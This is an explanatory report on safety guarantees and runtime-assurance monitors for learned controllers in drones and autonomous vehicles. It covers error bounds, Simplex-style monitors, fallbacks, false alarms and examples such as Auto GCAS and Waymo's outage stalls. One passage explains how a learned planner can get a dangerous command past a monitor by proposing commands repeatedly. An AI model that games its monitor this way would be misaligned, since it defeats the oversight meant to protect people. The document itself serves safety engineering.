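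Researchers disagree about what to call these results. Leeman and colleagues call them hard guarantees, provided the error bound is valid. Miao and colleagues call them semi-formal guarantees, and Yun and Azizan call them empirical assurances.

A good argument for the stronger word is that engineers can use a conditional guarantee's stated assumptions to work out where to look when something goes wrong. A crash by a policy with no stated assumptions is much harder to learn from. In Miao and colleagues' tests, all 12 unsafe runs that the correction couldn't rescue had the same cause, which they could find in the logs and measure.

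*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* argues that samples are a poor source of error bounds in its own field, because a worst-case proof needs the largest possible error and samples reveal little about that. Resampling the data generally doesn't give a reliable estimate of a maximum, and one common measure of rare, severe losses needs billions of samples for 99.999 per cent reliability. Those samples would also have to come from the controller that will fly, because a new controller changes the data.

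The proofs in these papers can fairly be called guarantees that the vehicle stays safe if its errors stay below ε. In all of them, whether the errors will stay below ε in a new place still has to be predicted from measurements made elsewhere.

The other complaint is that a bound wide enough to be trusted leaves a vehicle that can't do its job. The tests that measured both suggest that the relationship is loose:

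| Method and test | How often the bound held | Runs without a safety violation | Effect on the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATOM-CBF, single-network score, car | 21% for distance | 100% | Reached the goal in 96% of runs |
| ATOM-CBF, five-network score, car | 70% for distance | 100% | Reached the goal in 34% of runs |
| Reversed perception contract, car | 91% | 78% | Rescued runs took 2.8% longer |
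| VISION-SLS, car | 99% | 98% | Reached the goal in 99% of runs |

The tasks differ too much for the methods to be ranked, but the bound that failed most often still prevented every collision. A filter depends on its bound mainly when an obstacle is close and the error is in the dangerous direction, while overall coverage also includes all other moments. Of the two ATOM-CBF bounds, the one that held more often also left the car stuck more often.

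A constant bound is the most restrictive kind, because the vehicle has to keep its worst-case margin everywhere. On a racecourse, a varying bound could be tight at the gates and loose between them, but to calibrate it, a team would need to know the drone's true position at every gate over many flights.

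## What should the vehicle do when it can no longer trust its estimate?

An error bound measured in one place may not hold in another, so a vehicle also needs a plan for when its estimate becomes too poor to act on. Without a radio link, it can't pass the problem to a person, so it has to detect the problem itself and choose a fallback that doesn't depend on the part of the estimate that has failed.

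### A monitor and a backup

Runtime assurance lets an unverified controller run a vehicle while a simpler, verified system checks it and can intervene. Safety filters are one form. Another is the Simplex architecture, dating from the 1990s, in which a monitor can switch control from the main controller to a backup that performs a simple manoeuvre, such as stopping.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain how a monitor can decide when to switch. A common version works like this:

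1. The monitor predicts where the main controller's next command would take the vehicle.
2. It simulates the backup manoeuvre from there.
3. It allows the command if the simulated path is safe and ends in a state where the vehicle can stay safe. A quadrotor can come to rest, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit.
4. Otherwise it switches to the backup at once, while the manoeuvre can still succeed.

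The F-16 fighter has had a system of this kind, Auto GCAS, since 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Like a safety filter, the system works without a model of how the main controller, here the pilot, makes decisions.

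A learned planner can weaken a monitor by proposing another command whenever the monitor rejects one. Suppose the monitor wrongly approves 5 per cent of dangerous commands, and its mistakes are independent. If every proposal is dangerous, the monitor has a 40 per cent chance of approving one within ten proposals and a 92 per cent chance within fifty. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* and recommend that the monitor work out the whole set of safe commands before it checks any proposal.

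### When the monitor has the same bad estimate

The monitor's simulation starts from the state estimate, and the backup usually uses the same estimate to steer, so one error in it can make the learned controller, the monitor and the backup all go wrong at once.

Shared errors like this can remove most of the benefit of a monitor. Suppose a learned controller issues a dangerous command on one flight in 1,000, and the monitor misses one in 100 of those commands. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through on one flight in 100,000. But if half of the dangerous commands come from a wrong estimate that also makes the monitor miss them, the rate rises to about one flight in 2,000.

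The designers of Auto GCAS had to consider that a failure of the inertial navigation system could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground. One requirement is that Auto GCAS not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed. This makes sense with a pilot on board, but on a drone without a pilot or a link, turning off the backup would leave the learned controller in charge with the same faulty estimate.

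A monitor with its own sensor avoids some of these shared errors. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving car with a separate safety layer that finds obstacles by lidar, using geometry instead of a neural network. At a distance x, the layer is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm. Because the lidar measures the distance to an obstacle directly, drift in the car's estimate of its global position doesn't affect the check. The check still depends on the car's speed, which determines the stopping distance.

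Bansal and colleagues also let the safety layer use some neural network outputs, provided they don't depend on the network it is checking. By their definition, two networks that process the same camera's images can count as independent, although a dirty lens could cause errors in both. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) points out that putting the monitor and controller in separate modules doesn't make them independent. Engineers also have to examine shared sensors, power supplies, processors, memory and timing.

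Even a perfectly independent monitor can't distinguish two states that produce the same sensor data. Suppose a command is safe in one state and dangerous in another. Let β be the probability that the monitor blocks it where it is safe, and α the probability that it approves it where it is dangerous. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

where δ measures how different the sensor data are in the two states, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). When δ = 0, the monitor must approve the command equally often in both states. If it approves the command at most 1 per cent of the time where it is dangerous, it must block it at least 99 per cent of the time where it is safe.

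Wan and colleagues list three ways to operate safely despite this limit. Designers can show in advance that the vehicle will never reach the dangerous state. The vehicle can use only commands that are safe in both states. If no such command exists, it can switch to a separately verified fallback, which must also be safe in both states.

### What each fallback needs to know

| Fallback | States it needs | Likely result if they are wrong |
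| --- | --- | --- |
| Level out | Roll and pitch | The drone accelerates sideways or tips over |
| Hover | Roll, pitch, velocity and height | It drifts away, climbs or sinks |
| Land | Roll, pitch, height and ground speed | It hits the ground too hard or while moving sideways |
| Return home | All of these, plus position and heading | It flies to the wrong place |

Without satellite navigation, a drone's position estimate usually drifts first. Its velocity estimate follows if the camera stops working, and its tilt estimate usually lasts longest. A drone that can no longer find its way home can therefore often still land, but it has to do so before its velocity estimate fails too.

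Two widely used open-source autopilots have fallbacks of this kind, though some assume that a pilot is available. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, if the estimator fails in a flight mode that needs a position, the drone lands by default while the pilot controls its tilt. Without a pilot, a drone that only stays level drifts with the wind. During a 20-second descent from 20 m at 1 m/s, a 3 m/s wind could carry it up to 60 m. It could also touch down moving sideways at nearly 3 m/s. The Ingenuity helicopter's last flight probably ended with a fast sideways landing.

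A fallback can also fail because its designers made it require something it doesn't need. In a PX4 forum thread, *Sudden Motor Stop Mid-Air*, a user asks why the autopilot needs a barometer for an emergency landing and shuts down the drone in flight without one. A developer replies that the emergency descent has not needed a valid height estimate since version 1.16.

NASA flight tests described by Ancel (2024) had separate contingencies for losing navigation and losing the control link, but jamming can cause both at once. When several faults trigger different responses, PX4 takes the most severe one, according to its *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. For example, landing takes priority over returning home, which is sensible when the drone has lost the position estimate it needs to fly there.

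### How far the vehicle can go

If the position error grows by a fraction r of the distance travelled, a vehicle with a clearance c can travel

distance = c/r

before the error could use up its clearance. With 1 m of clearance, a drift of 2 per cent allows 50 m. A drift of 18 per cent, the most that the walking robot's odometry showed in the earlier test, allows only 5.6 m.

The vehicle has to come to a stop within that distance. At 5 m/s with braking of 5 m/s², it needs 2.5 m to stop, so at 18 per cent drift it must begin braking by the 3.1 m mark. Any error already present when the last landmark disappears reduces the clearance left for drift. If that error is 0.3 m, only 0.7 m is left, which cuts the total distance, including braking, to 35 m at 2 per cent drift and 3.9 m at 18 per cent.

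If the vehicle may have to go back to its last landmark, it should turn round halfway, after 25 m at 2 per cent drift. This is the worst case, because some errors cancel on the way back, such as those from odometry that underestimates distance by the same percentage in both directions.

A drone relying on its IMU alone has a time limit instead. With the earlier accelerometer bias of 0.02 m/s², it drifts through 1 m of clearance in 10 seconds, even while trying to hover.

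### Slow down, stop, land or look for landmarks

Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and reduces blur in camera images. But as the KAIST team's choice of speed for the drag race showed, it also gives time-dependent drift longer to grow. Suppose the camera can't find any features, and the next usable landmark is 30 m ahead. At 5 m/s, the drone gets there in 6 seconds with a position error of 0.36 m from the accelerometer bias. At 1 m/s, it takes 30 seconds and the error is 9 m.

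Stopping suits vehicles on the ground. Once the wheels are still and the brakes are on, a rover's velocity is known to be zero, so its position error stops growing. A drone that stops in the air still has to hold its position, so its drift continues.

Landing ends the drift, but a longer descent gives the velocity error more time to grow. With the same bias, descending at 1 m/s adds 0.2 m/s of velocity error over 10 m and 1.0 m/s over 50 m. Ingenuity could stop using its camera near the ground because that part of the descent took only a few seconds. The drone also needs a suitable place to land, and its camera may no longer be able to find one.

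Moving to regain landmarks is the only one of the four options that can restore the position estimate, but it uses up more of the remaining clearance. If the last landmark is 10 m behind, going back adds at most 0.2 m of error at 2 per cent drift and 1.8 m at 18 per cent. A drone with a downward camera can also climb. Doubling its height doubles the width of the ground it sees, which may bring features into view at the edge of a featureless area. Climbing requires a good tilt estimate and clear air above, but not a good position estimate. The later descent will take longer.

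The best fallback depends on which part of the estimate has failed. A vehicle with plenty of clearance and a landmark nearby should usually go back to the landmark. A drone that is losing its velocity estimate over flat, empty ground should probably land straight away.

### The cost of a false alarm

Monitors can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot expected pilots to switch Auto GCAS off after a single false recovery. The designers therefore ranked avoiding harm and interference above preventing collisions. They wanted the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained in which a recovery could succeed.

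On a vehicle without a link, nobody can cancel a false alarm or switch off a faulty monitor. A monitor that checks 30 images a second and gives one false alarm per 100,000 checks would interrupt the vehicle about once an hour. Requiring several failed checks in a row reduces false alarms, but it also delays the response. According to *GPS Failsafe and Glitch Protection*, ArduPilot waits at least 5 seconds before it responds to bad satellite positions. At 10 m/s, a drone travels 50 m in that time, which is the whole distance allowed at 2 per cent drift.

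The right threshold also depends on how well the fallback works with a bad estimate. Suppose flying on destroys the drone 60 per cent of the time with a bad estimate and never with a good one, while landing destroys it 10 per cent of the time whatever the estimate. Landing is then better once the probability of a bad estimate exceeds 17 per cent. If landing relies on the same estimate, and a bad estimate raises the risk of landing to 50 per cent, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

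Designers can also make each false alarm less disruptive. Bansal and colleagues built on a system whose safety layer could only bring the car to a full stop. Their version of the layer first sends the main controller the limits that its command broke, so that the controller can generate another command. It stops the car only if the new command also fails the check.

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. If it returns control as soon as the danger passes, control may switch rapidly back and forth. Some systems wait for a person to reset them, which would strand a vehicle without a link. It might be better for such a vehicle to return control only after its position estimate has matched a known landmark several times.

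### Vehicles that ask for help

Waymo's robotaxis can contact people for help, but this also has limits. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

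Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed. Waymo acknowledges that slow responses added to congestion in some cases. This is consistent with the reports of cars stopping while they waited for a response, but Waymo doesn't say how many cars were delayed or for how long.

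A queue like this can grow quickly. If cars send 100 requests a minute and staff can answer 80, 600 requests are unanswered after half an hour, and a new one has to wait seven and a half minutes. The power cut made many cars need help at once, so staffing for an average day wasn't enough. Some robotaxis also blocked others, according to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Remote staff can't easily resolve this if they deal with each car separately.

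Waymo paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park. It is now giving them more information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. A vehicle without an outside link couldn't receive that information or the instruction to park. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that a robot's essential local protection keep working when remote services fail.

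### The US Navy's ship landing

On 14 October 2026 the US Navy announced that a drone had carried out mission tasks and landed on a pitching ship without satellite navigation or a pilot. According to Seapower Magazine's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026), the drone used its own cameras, motion sensors and electronics. Its software recognises the ship's shape and predicts how the deck will rise and fall. Earlier landings depended on equipment on the ship. In 2006, for example, a Fire Scout helicopter drone landed using the ship's radar, according to TechRadar's *GPS is the first operational link an adversary severs*.

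The Vanguard USA's *Navy drone lands on a moving ship without GPS or a pilot* notes that the Navy didn't name the aircraft, the ship or the date of the test. The Navy also didn't say how many landings were attempted, how many succeeded or whether the controller was learned. The announcement therefore shows that such a landing is possible, but not how reliable it is or how a neural network would perform. The next stage is operational testing on fleet platforms.

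Landing on a ship in view is also easier in one respect than navigating to it, because the drone needs its position relative to the deck, which the camera can measure directly, so earlier drift no longer matters. Finding the ship again after a long flight is harder, because a ship moving at 10 m/s travels 36 km in an hour. If the drone can't find it, most of the usual fallbacks would bring the drone down in the sea.

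### An aviation standard for learned functions

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe the second edition of an industry standard for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft, while it was still in preparation. It covers any complex function that developers can't certify in the usual way, including a neural network. Three of its principles bear directly on state estimation:

- The monitor and backup must not use unassured data directly. Another component, the input manager, has to check the data first.
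- The monitor and backup must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed.
- At every operating point, there must be a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. Otherwise the aircraft may not operate there.

The output of a learned perception network would normally be unassured data. If the network is a drone's only source of position, the input manager has no independent data to compare its output with. The third principle would also rule out flying over featureless ground unless the drone had a backup that worked without its camera. The published edition (ASTM, 2021) includes worked examples of a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network that adapts an aircraft's flight control.

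### Operating without a link where people are at risk

The military case for operating without a link is that an enemy will cut it. Todd Evans, the admiral in charge of the Navy centre that developed the landing software, argues that autonomy gives sailors a significant advantage where jamming blocks satellites and communications. Experts interviewed by the Ukrainian news agency UNN in *Without GPS and constant communication* describe drones that continue their task after jamming cuts off the operator. The San Francisco power cut suggests a similar argument for civilian vehicles, because those that wait for permission can block a street when people need it most.

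The main objection is that nobody can correct an error after the link has gone. One of UNN's experts gives the example of a drone sent 200 km on its own. If its system makes an error on the way, it could endanger friendly forces or civilians. Irina Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian weapons company Fire Point, uses image matching for final course corrections but believes a person should make the final decision.

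At 2 per cent drift, a 200 km flight without landmarks could end 4 km from its target. Map matching can greatly reduce that error, but a wrong match could send the vehicle somewhere else entirely. For civilian flights, the strongest protection is a route with no people anywhere the vehicle could drift, because it doesn't depend on the estimate. At 2 per cent drift, a 10 km flight would need at least 200 m of empty ground on each side by the end, plus room for the vehicle to stop or fall. Planners may find such a route over sea or desert, but probably not through a city.
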